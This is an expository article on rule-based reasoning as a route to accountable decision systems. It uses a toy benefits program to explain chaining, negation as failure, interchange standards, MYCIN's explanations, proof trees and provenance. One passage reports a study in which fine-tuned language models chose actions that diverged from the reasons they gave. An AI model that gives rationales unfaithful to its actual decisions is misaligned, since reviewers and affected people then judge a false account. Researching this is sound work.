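# Rule-based reasoning as a route to accountable AI: the work of the RuleML and RR communities

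## How does a rule-based system reach a decision, and what would make it accountable?

A rule-based system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit if-then statements to the facts of a case. People write these statements, often from a source such as a statute or a bank's lending policy. In the early 1970s, Robert Kowalski in Edinburgh and Alain Colmerauer in Marseille worked out how a computer could run logical sentences as a program, which led to the language Prolog in 1972. *Logic programming applications* (Liu, 2018) surveys what people have built on this idea since, from database queries and access control to text processing and decision-making.

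Most current AI models learn their behaviour from data, and it is often hard to say why such a model refused a particular loan. Much of the present interest in rule-based systems arises because they seem to avoid this difficulty: anyone who has the rules and the facts can retrace the decision. The 2025 call for papers for RuleML+RR, a conference on rules and reasoning, invited work on this kind of explainable algorithmic decision-making. A decision that can be retraced may still not be accountable. A small example helps to show how a rule-based system reaches a decision and what else accountability might require.

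### A benefit program in three rules

Suppose a benefits office makes a payment to residents whose income is under 20,000 a year, unless its records show them to be excluded. A programmer could write the policy like this:

```
eligible(X)    if  resident(X) and low_income(X) and not excluded(X)
low_income(X)  if  income(X, A) and A < 20000
excluded(X)    if  fraud_penalty(X)
```

Each line is a rule: a statement that the conclusion on the left (the head) holds whenever the conditions on the right (the body) hold. X stands for any person and A for any amount. A fact is a statement about particular things, which either comes in as input or follows from a rule. The office holds these facts about two applicants, Nora and Piet:

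```
resident(nora)    income(nora, 14500)
resident(piet)    income(piet, 17000)    fraud_penalty(piet)
```

A rule engine is a program that applies rules to facts to derive new facts. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts, matches them against the bodies of the rules, adds every conclusion that follows, and repeats the process until it finds nothing new. *Horn Binary Serialization Analysis* (2016) names CLIPS and JESS as systems that work this way. In the first round here, the low-income rule applies to both applicants and the exclusion rule applies to Piet, so the engine adds low_income(nora), low_income(piet) and excluded(piet). In the second round, the eligibility rule applies to Nora, who is a resident with a low income and is not among the excluded, but not to Piet. A third round adds nothing, so the engine stops with Nora as the only eligible person.

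The engine has to finish deriving exclusions before it tests "not excluded". Otherwise it might grant Piet the payment before reaching his penalty. Engines therefore compute such conditions in order of dependency, as Liu describes. With rules like these, the process also always ends, because the file mentions only a finite number of people and amounts. An engine can run forever only if the rules create new objects, as in a rule that derives from each positive number that its successor is also positive.

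Backward chaining starts from the question. Suppose a clerk wants to know whether Piet is eligible. The engine finds the rule whose head matches and turns the conditions in its body into three smaller questions. A stored fact shows that Piet is a resident, and his income of 17,000 is under the limit in the low-income rule. The third condition is that Piet is not excluded, so the engine tries to prove that he is. It succeeds, using the exclusion rule and the penalty on file, so the condition fails. No other rule concludes eligibility, so the answer is no. For Nora, the engine cannot prove an exclusion, and the answer is yes. The successful steps of such a search form a proof tree, which is usually the basis for an explanation. Forward chaining suits an office that recalculates everybody's entitlement overnight, while backward chaining uses only the rules and facts relevant to the clerk's question.

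Both procedures use the same three rules and reach the same answers, and in this sense the rules are declarative. The author writes down what holds, and the engine determines the direction and order of the computation and which indexes over the data to use. Someone checking the policy can read the eligibility rule as a sentence about people and incomes without following the algorithm.

Practical languages are not declarative throughout. In Prolog, the order of the conditions steers the search, and an operator called the cut prunes the search in ways that can change what a program means. Liu says that poor performance gave rise to such features, and that they have led people to write obscure logic programs. Even in a purely declarative language, understanding one rule can require reading others. The condition "not excluded" in an eligibility rule depends on every rule in the program that concludes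 an exclusion, so a reader who misses a recently added one will misread the eligibility rule.

### When a record is missing

The engine tries to prove that Nora is excluded and, when it fails, concludes that she is not, without proving this directly. This is negation as failure, which treats a statement as false because the system cannot derive it. It relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever does not follow from the given facts and rules is false.

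Suppose Piet has a fraud penalty, but the court's message never reached the office, so his file lacks the entry. The engine searches for proof of an exclusion, finds none, and grants him the payment. Every step of the inference is valid, and an auditor who reruns the program on the same file will get the same result. If the office instead loses the record of Nora's residence, the engine cannot prove a condition she must meet, and refuses her. Whether a condition is phrased positively or negatively therefore determines whether a missing record harms the applicant or the office.

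The assumption does no harm where the records are complete. A passenger who finds no 9:15 train in the timetable can conclude that none runs. For cases where the records may be incomplete, some rule languages have a stricter form of negation, called classical negation. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) illustrates the difference with a bus at a railway crossing. Under negation as failure, the bus may cross if nothing proves that a train is coming, even if the reason is a broken sensor. Under classical negation, it may cross only if something proves that no train is coming, such as a sensor signal that the track is clear. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses a crossing with three outcomes: a traveller who can prove that the track is clear crosses, one who can prove that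 a train is coming waits, and one who can prove neither listens.

The benefits office could borrow that design. It would grant the payment only after the penalty register confirmed that the applicant had no penalty, refuse it if the register showed one, and send the case to a caseworker if the register returned no answer. Piet's missing record would then lead to a delay and a telephone call. A caseworker would have to handle every case in which the register returned no answer, which is presumably why an office might prefer the cruder rule.

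Negation can also leave the answer open. If two payments are each open only to people who do not receive the other, the rules do not settle which one Nora gets. Liu notes that there is no universal agreement on what recursive rules with negation mean, and describes two dominant readings. The well-founded semantics would leave both of Nora's payments undefined, while the stable model semantics would give two acceptable solutions, one for each payment. Most administrative rules avoid such circularity, but explicit rules alone do not guarantee a single definite result.

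### The same applicants and a learned model

A learned model is a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from people who write it down. Suppose the office trains one on its past decisions, and the fitting procedure arrives at this score, with a grant for anything above zero:

score = 3 + 1 × (resident) − 0.2 × (income in thousands) − 2.5 × (fraud penalty)

Nora scores 3 + 1 − 2.9 = 1.1 and gets the payment. Piet scores 3 + 1 − 3.4 − 2.5 = −1.9 and does not. For residents without a penalty, the model puts the cut-off at exactly 20,000. But a non-resident with an income of 10,000 scores 3 − 2 = 1 and also gets the payment. The weighted sum lets a low enough income make up for not living in the country, which the rule never allows. The old files may have held too few poor non-residents for the fitting to correct this error.

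A model with four numbers is easy to understand because anybody can do the sum. Many models now in use, however, have millions or billions of weights, and no single weight stands for anything like residence. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), such models often work as black boxes, unlike traditional rule-based software, and after a failure it can be unclear whether the design, the training data, an unforeseen interaction or a user's misuse caused it.

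People who need reasons from a model of that size often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. The method might vary Piet's details one by one and report that the penalty moved his score most. Such an explanation can be helpful and still be wrong about the model. A faithful explanation describes the process that actually produced the decision. The rule engine has an advantage here because the list of rules and facts it used for Piet is that process, but the advantage lasts only as long as the letter Piet receives comes from that list.

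### Accountability as a relation

Much of the work on algorithms now relies on a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He wanted a narrow definition because the word had become a general term of praise for good government, and nobody can check whether an agency is accountable in such a broad sense.

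Suppose the benefits office refuses Piet because of a penalty that belongs to another man with the same name. The office is the actor, which chose the program and runs it. The forum might be an appeal tribunal. The office must tell the tribunal what it did and why that was right, and the tribunal can ask where the penalty record came from and overturn the refusal. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise it is merely providing information, though some scholars require only reporting and debate. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament can put pressure on the minister.

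If the office only put its three rules on a website, it would be transparent. Bovens considers transparency a very important prerequisite for accountability, but not enough on its own, because publication doesn't necessarily lead to scrutiny by any particular forum.

Computer scientists sometimes use "accountable" to describe a property of software. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which deals with matching patients to clinical trials, defines an accountable decision-maker as a function with four outputs: the decision, a trace of its logical derivation, the assumptions on which it rests, and the conditions that would reverse it. The list of assumptions is useful because it covers the values that neither the case nor the policy establishes. On Piet's incomplete file, it would include "no fraud penalty", which a caseworker ought to see. In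 Bovens's terms, though, all four outputs are material for an account that somebody still has to give to somebody else. *FunnelAudit* (2026), on recommender systems, shares this view and requires an object, a standard and a forum with defined authority. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, likewise holds that an accountability relation exists only where there is an actor, a forum, standards, a process for calling the actor to explain, and implications that follow.

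### Inspection, explanation and audit

What a system can contribute to this relation comes in three forms, and arguments about "explainable" AI often run them together.

Inspection means examining the rules before anyone uses them. For example, a lawyer can compare the eligibility rule with the statute and notice that the rule has no provision for couples. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) distinguishes two properties relevant to inspection. A system is simulatable if a person can mentally follow each step of the decision, and decomposable if every component makes sense by itself. The toy program has both properties, but a rule base of several thousand rules may be decomposable without being simulatable. Inspection happens before there is any conduct to answer for, whereas Bovens treats account-giving as retrospective, a point that *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists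 among the few on which scholars roughly agree. Inspection still prevents errors and gives a later forum a standard to judge by.

An explanation concerns one decision, such as the refusal of Piet, and this is where faithfulness matters most. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *Follow the Norm*. Following Bovens, they argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not the actor's unobservable inner processes, so a language model's rationale can serve as evidence even if the model made it up afterwards. Their own experiment weakens this argument. They further trained three language models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, tested them on moral dilemmas, and found that the actions the models chose diverged systematically from the reasons they gave. A tribunal that had only the reasons would be judging the wrong thing. Bovens's forum can also question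 whether the information is adequate, but for that it needs something to check the account against, and rules that it can rerun on the same facts would be enough.

An auditor examines many decisions together and might ask whether refusals fall mostly on one district, or how many grants relied on a register that never responded. This requires stored records of the inputs and of the version of the rules in force on the day, because an explanation of a single decision, however faithful, can't show such patterns. *Accountability Capture* (2025), again drawing on Bovens, adds that record-keeping supports accountability where the records help someone give an account to a forum.

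The claim examined here is that explicit rules make AI systems accountable by providing inspection, explanation and audit together. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) makes one of the strongest versions of the technical part of this claim, arguing that the rules and input data are enough to reconstruct a decision and that opacity is "absent by definition". Solozobov compares four kinds of system by how much of a six-part decision record each can fill. Deterministic rule engines fill five parts by construction, conventional learned models with human oversight fill few, and systems of autonomous agents fill none. He designed the schema and scored the systems himself, so the scores indicate what rules make possible but are little evidence of how agencies behave. He also concedes that tamper-proof, time-ordered records need extra logging that the rules do not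 produce. Finally, he distinguishes replaying a decision from evaluating it, since a log may be enough to reproduce a refusal without showing whether the office had the right data.

Explicit rules may fail to make a system accountable for several reasons. The rules may be wrong. If a programmer types 2,000 instead of 20,000, every decision will still be consistent and traceable, and a faithful explanation will reproduce the mistake. The facts may be wrong, as with the penalty of Piet's namesake, and reading the rules will not reveal the error. An explanation may also be unreadable. A derivation of several hundred steps is faithful but useless to most applicants.

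Accountability can also fail because nobody has the power to object. Piet can receive a perfect explanation of his refusal and still have no tribunal to take it to, and public benefit systems with fully explicit rules have failed people in this way too. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which applies Bovens's model to people who challenge AI systems, observes that those challenged may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect responsibility or refuse to account at all. A readable rule base gives the objector better evidence but does not oblige the office to reply.

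## Who are the RuleML and RR communities, and what have they built?

A tribunal can do more with an agency's rules if it can run them on software the agency does not control. In 2000 this was seldom practical, because each rule engine had its own language. The RuleML initiative set out to remove this obstacle. Its founders mainly had electronic commerce in mind, but a tribunal's expert faces much the same problem as a trading partner.

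### From a markup language to a joint conference

Harold Boley, Benjamin Grosof and Said Tabet founded the Rule Markup Language (RuleML) initiative in 2000. According to Cover Pages, an online reference on markup languages, RuleML grew largely out of an earlier Business Rules Markup Language. In *Design Rationale of RuleML*, Boley, Tabet and Wagner date the start to an AI conference in August 2000. That November, Boley (2000) announced the initiative on several mailing lists as an open network of people from industry and universities, many of whom already had their own rule markup projects. Two years later, Grosof and Boley (2002) put the membership at about 35 institutions. Vendors of rule engines took part, as did financial and telecommunications companies that used them.

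The group's first annual workshop, held in 2002, covered business rules for the Semantic Web, a plan to publish data online in a form that programs can interpret. The workshop became a conference in 2005 and a symposium in 2007.

Researchers who came to rules from logic, databases and ontologies had a separate conference, Web Reasoning and Rule Systems (RR). An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the classes and relationships of a subject, for example by stating that every parent is a person. These researchers studied which combinations of rules and ontologies a computer can handle at all, and how much computation this takes, while the RuleML community contributed standards and business rule engines. The division was never strict. Michael Kifer, a leading figure in RuleML, published the framework of a major interchange standard in the 2008 RR proceedings. The two conference series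 merged in 2017 as RuleML+RR.

### A rule locked in one engine

Suppose the benefits office and the tribunal's expert use engines from different vendors, and the expert cannot load the office's three rules into hers. She can retype them in her own engine's language, but if the two engines then give different results for Piet, the cause may be an error in her translation. If she borrows the office's engine instead, she will reproduce any bug it has.

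Chris Welty, who co-chaired a later working group on rule interchange while at IBM, estimated in *RIF Design* that hundreds if not thousands of rule systems existed. The members of his group alone represented more than 20. For 20 systems to exchange rules directly, each ordered pair needs its own translator, which makes 20 × 19 = 380. With a common language, each system needs only one translator into it and one out of it, for a total of 40.

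RuleML was an attempt at the common language. The shortest rule in the benefits program is this one:

```
excluded(X)  if  fraud_penalty(X)
```

In version 0.8 of RuleML, it becomes:

```
<imp>
  <_head>
    <atom>
      <_opr><rel>excluded</rel></_opr>
      <var>X</var>
    </atom>
  </_head>
  <_body>
    <atom>
      <_opr><rel>fraud_penalty</rel></_opr>
      <var>X</var>
    </atom>
  </_body>
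</imp>
```

The outer tag marks an implication, and the head and body are the same as in the one-line version. Each atom names a relation and the variable it applies to. If a rule has several conditions, an extra tag joins them with "and". Rule writers can also attach a web address to a name, so two offices can check whether they mean the same thing by "resident".

The markup is for programs, and a translator turns it into the notation of a particular engine. DAML's *Rule Markup Language (RuleML)* (2003), a summary from an American research programme on web languages, lists translators for Jess, several versions of Prolog and a Semantic Web engine called cwm.

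RuleML was a family of languages from the start, so an engine that could read the shared tags could not necessarily run every RuleML file. Version 0.8 had twelve sublanguages for derivation rules, which add conclusions to the known facts. The designers began with Datalog, a language of recursive rules over database facts in which queries always terminate in its basic form, and worked up to more expressive logics. They also planned for reaction rules, which carry out an action when an event occurs. An engine built for Datalog has no obvious way to run these. Boley and colleagues chose this design because the communities they hoped to serve, from e-commerce to intelligent agents, needed different things from rules.

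### SWRL, RIF and decision tables

In May 2004 a group that included all three RuleML founders submitted the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. SWRL adds rules to OWL, the W3C's language for ontologies. OWL could not then express that a parent's brother is an uncle, while SWRL can:

```
hasParent(x, y) and hasBrother(y, z)  implies  hasUncle(x, z)
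```

The combination is so expressive that no program can answer every question about a SWRL rule base in finite time. Developers avoid this problem by supporting only part of the language, or by applying the rules only to individuals named in the data. Some ontology builders use SWRL, and the ontology editor Protégé and the graph database Stardog support it.

However, SWRL is a poor fit for the benefits office because, like OWL, it assumes an open world, in which a statement that does not follow from the data may still be true. A SWRL rule that requires Nora not to be excluded would not apply to her, because the lack of a penalty on her file does not rule out an exclusion.

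The W3C's own attempt at interchange began with a workshop in April 2005. In *RuleML Overview and Position Statement*, RuleML leaders Boley, Dean and colleagues (2005) proposed to standardise Datalog-like rules with negation as failure in about nine months, together with some of ten optional features, such as priorities between conflicting rules. They invited participants to vote for their favourite features and planned to add more in a second phase of six to nine months. The W3C chartered a working group late that year. It started with more than 50 members and took four and a half years, finishing in June 2010.

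The result was the Rule Interchange Format (RIF), which has three standard dialects:

- Core contains what most rule languages have in common.
- The Basic Logic Dialect (BLD) adds features for logic-based systems, such as functions and conclusions that two things are equal. It has no negation.
- The Production Rule Dialect (PRD) serves commercial engines whose rules carry out actions. A typical PRD rule changes a customer's status to "Gold" once purchases for the year exceed 5,000. It allows negation, and its rules can also delete facts.

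Core can express the benefits program's income and exclusion rules, but neither Core nor BLD can express its eligibility rule, because that rule contains "not excluded". PRD can express it, but the result can depend on the order in which the engine applies the rules, so the office would have to make sure that exclusions come first. Readers could then no longer take the rules as plain statements about people and incomes. Researchers wrote RIF dialects with negation as failure, including one for each of the two readings of negation that Liu describes, but the W3C did not endorse them.

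The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, took a more modest approach with Decision Model and Notation (DMN), whose first version appeared in 2015. Its best-known element is the decision table, in which each row is a rule. DAML's *RuleML Meets RDF* contains two business rules that fit this form well:

| Customer | Product | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| premium | regular | 5.0% |
| premium | luxury | 7.5% |

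A manager can check this table without knowing any logic. The gaps are also easy to see, since neither row covers a customer who is not premium. The table's "hit policy" determines what happens when rows overlap. The author can declare that only one row may ever match, or that the first matching row applies. DMN does not allow circular dependencies between decisions, so it cannot express the recursive definitions that Datalog handles, but a discount or a simple entitlement seldom needs them.

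Of these standards, DMN has the clearest place in business software today, and products such as Camunda and Drools run its tables directly. RIF remains an official recommendation, but the W3C has archived the RIF working group's wiki as inactive and is now drafting rules for web data again. *Stratified Negation in RDF Rules* (Küchenmeister, Ivliev and colleagues, 2026) cites a W3C working draft of April 2026 called *SHACL 1.2 Rules*. The paper studies negation in rules over RDF, the W3C's format for web data, so researchers are still working on conditions like "not excluded" more than twenty years after SWRL. RuleML also continues through offshoots such as LegalRuleML, a standard for marking up legal norms.

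### Why there is no common rule language

The main obstacle was that different systems can give the same rule different meanings. Welty called it a utopian ideal to have a single language that every system could translate to and from, and gave the incompatibility between open-world and closed-world systems as an example. A translator that copies the eligibility rule word for word from one kind of system to the other changes the decision about Nora. To preserve the decision, the translator has to add something, such as a statement that the penalty register is complete, and only the office knows whether that statement is true.

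Welty's alternative was a common core and about five dialects, with translations between every pair of them. In theory, this still requires few translators. If each of 20 systems translates to and from one dialect, that takes 40 translators, plus 5 × 4 = 20 between the dialects. But the differences in meaning reappear in the translations between dialects, and the W3C eventually standardised only two dialects besides the core.

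Vendors' interests also mattered. The 2005 workshop made it clear that one language would not serve everybody, and Welty later described its outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing course alone. A vendor that adopted a common format alone would pay for the translation and gain little until its competitors followed. It would also make it easier for its customers to leave, although it is hard to say how much this influenced the companies involved.

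The failure matters less for accountability than it might seem, because a tribunal does not need every engine to understand every rule. It needs the office's rules, a precise definition of what they mean, and a second program that follows the same definition. This is often feasible within one family of languages. An open-source engine at least lets an expert examine the program as well as the rules. An office whose policy exists only in a proprietary product must give the tribunal access to that product or ask it to trust the output.

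### The communities today

RuleML+RR is now part of a larger event called "Declarative AI: Rules, Reasoning, Decisions, and Explanations". The event also includes DecisionCAMP, a meeting for people who build decision-management software, and the Reasoning Web summer school, which mainly teaches graduate students and early-career researchers. The 2025 event took place in Istanbul and included the 21st Reasoning Web school and the 17th DecisionCAMP (*Companion Proceedings of the 9th International Joint Conference on Rules and Reasoning*, CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2025).

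The field is small. Reviewers for the 2025 RuleML+RR conference accepted 12 full and 2 short papers from 34 submissions, according to the publisher's description in Schweitzer Online's *Rules and Reasoning* (2025). RuleML+RR's *Preface* (2025) to the companion volume lists 22 more papers: 9 from the Rule Challenge, 5 from doctoral students, 4 from industry and 4 from a session where researchers seek partners for their projects. The Rule Challenge, a competition for demonstrations, benchmarks and case studies, dates from 2007. Dörthe Arndt won its 2025 best paper award for a method that compiles rules in Notation3, a Semantic Web language, into Python functions, according to the International Center for Computational Logic's *Dörthe Arndt wins Rule Challenge Best Paper Award at RuleML+RR 2025* (2025).

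The links with industry have survived the merger. Luigi Bellomarini of the Bank of Italy, a co-author of the Datalog-based system Vadalog, was one of the industry chairs in 2025. The organisers scheduled the tenth conference for 24 to 26 August 2026 in Vilnius. *RuleML+RR 2026* (Šimkus, 2026) lists ontologies, reasoning, interoperability and constraints among the conference's main areas. ILLC's announcement, *10th International Joint Conference on Rules and Reasoning (RuleML+RR 2026)* (2026), particularly encourages work that joins databases and AI.

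The organisers name explainable decisions as an aim, and "Explanations" is in the title of the umbrella event. Sauerwald's *2nd Call for papers* (2025) includes a request for work on explainable decision-making in its submission instructions, but none of its seven topic headings mentions explanation. Petkevičius's *CFP* (2026) for the 2026 main track lists explainable AI with Datalog, schema validation, data quality and scalable reasoning. The summer school had a similar balance. Of the eleven tutorials in Petkevičius's *Last call* (2026), one covered explainable AI through symbolic methods and another covered provenance, the study of which data a result came from. Others dealt with planning, causality and reinforcement learning.

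The accepted papers are better evidence than the calls for papers. Of the 15 titles in the 2025 volume, including an invited paper, four mention explanation or interpretability. They concern industrial quality control, rules in knowledge graphs (databases of entities and their relationships), malware detection, and learning probabilistic models. A few others cover the related subjects of legal compliance and contesting claims. The rest include papers on when a simple way of evaluating Datalog works, how to update a virtual knowledge graph, and how to rank models of belief. Titles are a crude measure, since a paper on evaluating Datalog may well help someone build a faster explanation tool, but most of these researchers are evidently working on making rules expressive and fast.

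None of the 15 titles contains the word "accountability", but it appears in the 2026 call for the industry track. Petkevičius lists it there with fairness, compliance automation and auditable AI under one of five topics.

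## How does a rule system answer "why?" and "why not?"

The best-known early attempt to make a rule system explain its conclusions is MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. MYCIN used backward chaining and asked the doctor for any facts its rules needed. At any question, the doctor could type WHY to see how the answer would be used, or HOW to see how the program had reached an earlier conclusion.

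*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a MYCIN session. When the program prompts the doctor for whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays rule 37, the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY displays the next rule up, which uses the family to identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW and the number of a condition to see how MYCIN established it. For the oxygen condition, MYCIN displays the number of the rule it used, 27. For the gram stain, it prints "You said so"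 and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN answers both commands from a record called the history tree, moving up the tree for WHY and down for HOW. Each node represents a goal, such as identifying the organism, and records whether MYCIN asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and which condition stopped each rule that failed.

In MYCIN, WHY means only "why do you want this information?", as Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. Piet would have to type HOW to find out why the benefits office refused him.

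Clancey found a larger gap when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN can display the rule, but it has no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN also cannot explain the order of the conditions in a rule. The experts put "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" because they wanted to consider the disease in that order. But when several rules bear on the same goal, MYCIN tries them in the order in which people entered them, so there is no medical reason for that order.

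In his original report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey writes that only a deeper level of knowledge about diseases can support such rules. That knowledge may be hard to get. He reports that physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. He also thinks some rules need little support. Nobody needs a theory to accept that a male patient is not pregnant, but a rule about a drug's effect on bones depends on a causal process.

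The benefits office is in a better position than MYCIN's developers. Its rules don't include the reason the income limit is 20,000 rather than 22,000, but the office can attach the relevant section of the statute to the rule. This is the justification that matters in most appeals, because a tribunal normally has to apply the limit whether or not it agrees with it.

### Proof trees

Modern rule engines can answer a HOW question with a complete derivation. Here are two rules that work out which points in a network can reach which others:

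```
(1)  reaches(X, Y)  if  edge(X, Y)
(2)  reaches(X, Y)  if  reaches(X, Z) and reaches(Z, Y)
```

The database has three edges, from a to b, from b to c and from c to d. The engine concludes that a reaches d, and a proof tree shows how. Slightly simplified, the definition that Ivliev, Krötzsch and Marx (2026) use in *Recovering Explanations from Transformed Rule-Based Ontologies* goes as follows. A proof tree for a fact f, given a set of rules and a database D, is a finite tree with a fact at every node, such that:

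- The fact at the root is f.
- Every node with children also has a rule. Some assignment of constants to the rule's variables turns its head into the fact at the node, and its conditions into the facts at the children, one child for each condition.
- The fact at every leaf is in D.

For "a reaches d", this tree meets the definition:

```
reaches(a, d)              rule 2, with X = a, Z = b, Y = d
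├── reaches(a, b)          rule 1
│   └── edge(a, b)         input
└── reaches(b, d)          rule 2, with X = b, Z = c, Y = d
    ├── reaches(b, c)      rule 1
    │   └── edge(b, c)     input
    └── reaches(c, d)      rule 1
        └── edge(c, d)     input
```

Checking a proof tree is much easier than finding one. A checker visits each node, confirms that the rule fits, and looks up the leaves in the database. It needs no search and no complex data structures, so a tribunal's expert could write one herself and would not have to trust the office's engine.

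A conclusion can have many proofs. The engine could have split the path at c instead of b, which gives a second proof tree with the same three edges at its leaves. The number of trees grows quickly with the length of the path, and a path of ten edges has 4,862 under these two rules.

An explanation tool has to pick one proof, and a small one is usually the sensible choice. How hard it is to find depends on how size is measured. *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning* (Borgwardt, 2026), an invited talk on the family of logics behind the ontology language OWL, summarises the results. If the engine has a manageable list of possible inference steps, it can find the proof tree with the fewest nodes, or the shallowest one, with a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. If a step that occurs several times in the proof counts only once, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method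 solves every case efficiently.

### Which records does a conclusion rest on?

The 4,862 trees all use the same ten edges, and someone who only wants to check the data can ignore the differences between them. Why-provenance does this by keeping the leaves and discarding the rest. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, define the support of a proof tree as the set of facts at its leaves. The why-provenance of a fact f is then the collection of all supports:

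why(f) = { support(T) : T is a proof tree for f }

For a graph with two routes from a to d, one through b and one through c, it has two members:

why(reaches(a, d)) = { {edge(a, b), edge(b, d)}, {edge(a, c), edge(c, d)} }

When either of two sets of facts is enough for a conclusion, anyone who wants to overturn it has to discredit at least one fact in each set. If the office could exclude people for unpaid debts as well as for fraud, and Piet's file contained both, he would remain excluded even after proving that the fraud penalty belongs to his namesake. A letter that gave only one of the two grounds would be true, but it would lead him to make an appeal he could not win.

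Why-provenance leaves out the rules and the steps that lead from the facts to the conclusion. Borgwardt discusses a similar notion for ontologies, a minimal set of statements from which a conclusion follows. He thinks such sets are often enough, but that novices, and anyone facing complicated reasoning, sometimes need the proof.

The definition also allows some odd explanations. If the graph has an edge from b back to a, a proof tree can go from a to b, back to a, to b again and on to d. Its support then includes the return edge, which isn't needed to reach d. Calautti and colleagues therefore also study a stricter version that allows only unambiguous proof trees, in which a fact that appears more than once must have the same derivation each time. This excludes the detour, because it derives "a reaches b" in two different ways.

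The number of sensible explanations can still be very large. Joining ten of these two-route graphs end to end gives a graph with 40 edges. A path from one end to the other chooses between two routes ten times, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 explanations of 20 edges each, and many pairs of them differ at only one split.

Because 1,024 explanations are too many to read, Calautti and colleagues look for a few that differ from each other as much as possible. They measure the distance between two explanations by counting the facts that appear in one but not the other. The user chooses a number k, and the program looks for the k explanations whose pairwise distances have the largest sum. In the row of ten, a route and its exact opposite share no edges and differ on 40 facts, which is the best possible score for k = 2.

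The sum is a less convincing measure for k = 3. The highest possible score is 80, and adding any third route to the two opposite routes achieves it, because at each split the third route agrees with one of them and disagrees with the other. A third explanation that is almost a copy of the first therefore counts as optimal. Calautti and colleagues name the smallest distance between any two explanations as the natural measure to try next, which would rule out near-copies.

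Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard even for some programs with a single rule. Calautti and colleagues translated the problem into linear constraints over whole numbers and ran a commercial solver on it. Their tests included a Facebook friendship graph and a data-flow analysis of the Linux kernel with 44 million input facts. The solver usually found the best two or three explanations within seconds, but some cases took minutes, and many of the harder cases with larger sets hit the ten-minute limit. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the explanation that increases the total score most, nearly always finished in under a second. Its score is guaranteed to be at least half the best possible score, or optimum, and was usually close to the optimum. Its worst average result was for pairs of explanations in the Facebook graph, where the optimum was 1.4 times the greedy score.

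Not every application has this problem. In tests on Galen, a medical ontology, most sampled answers had only one explanation, and in a graph of Bitcoin users only 6 of the 100 sampled answers had five or more. Decisions about benefits are probably closer to these cases, because a refusal seldom has hundreds of independent grounds.

### Proofs that use rules nobody wrote

So far, the proof has used the rules in the file, but fast engines often rewrite those rules before running them. To reduce the work, an engine might merge rules, drop arguments that make no difference, or restrict the computation to what the question needs. The rewritten program reaches the same conclusions through different proofs.

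An engine might replace the two rules for reaches with these:

```
(3)  reaches(X, Y)  if  edge(X, Y)
(4)  reaches(X, Y)  if  reaches(X, Z) and edge(Z, Y)
```

Ivliev and colleagues call the original program bushy, because it can split a path anywhere, and the new one left-linear, because it extends a path by one edge at a time. The left-linear program has only one proof that a reaches d:

```
reaches(a, d)              rule 4, with X = a, Z = c, Y = d
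├── reaches(a, c)          rule 4, with X = a, Z = b, Y = c
│   ├── reaches(a, b)      rule 3
│   │   └── edge(a, b)     input
│   └── edge(b, c)         input
└── edge(c, d)             input
```

This accurately records the computation, but it cites rule 4, which is not in the file that people wrote and inspected. The benefits program has the same problem if the engine copies the income condition into the eligibility rule to save a step. Nora's explanation would then cite a rule that appears nowhere in the published policy, and it would omit the term "low income", which the policy defines.

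Ivliev and colleagues ask how to turn the recorded proof into a proof under the original rules. If the rewriting was correct, the engine can always do this by running the original program on only the input facts at the leaves of the recorded proof and noting which rule produced each new fact. For a fixed pair of programs, this takes time polynomial in the size of the recorded proof. It should also expose some errors in the rewriting, because if the original rules cannot derive the conclusion from those facts, the recorded proof does not support the decision.

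In the worst case there is probably no fundamentally easier way. Ivliev and colleagues show this with a pair of programs about logic circuits. The rewritten program only checks that every gate has its inputs, while the original also works out whether each gate is true or false. The recorded proof contains no truth values, so recovering the original proof means evaluating the whole circuit. This makes the task as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, provided the recorded proof stores repeated parts only once. If the proof is written out as a full tree, the known lower bound is weaker (hardness for LogCFL, a class of problems related to parsing nested structures), and the exact difficulty is an open question. These results concern specially built programs, and many practical rewritings are easier to undo.

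For such cases, Ivliev and colleagues propose two ways to specify the translation. The simpler one is a proof tree homomorphism, which has a template for each rewritten rule and applies it at every node. The template for rule 4 puts rule 2 at the node and adds a step with rule 1 that turns the edge into a reaches fact. Applied to the left-linear proof above, the templates produce a bushy proof that splits the path at c:

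```
reaches(a, d)              rule 2
├── reaches(a, c)          rule 2
│   ├── reaches(a, b)      rule 1
│   │   └── edge(a, b)     input
│   └── reaches(b, c)      rule 1
│       └── edge(b, c)     input
└── reaches(c, d)          rule 1
    └── edge(c, d)         input
```

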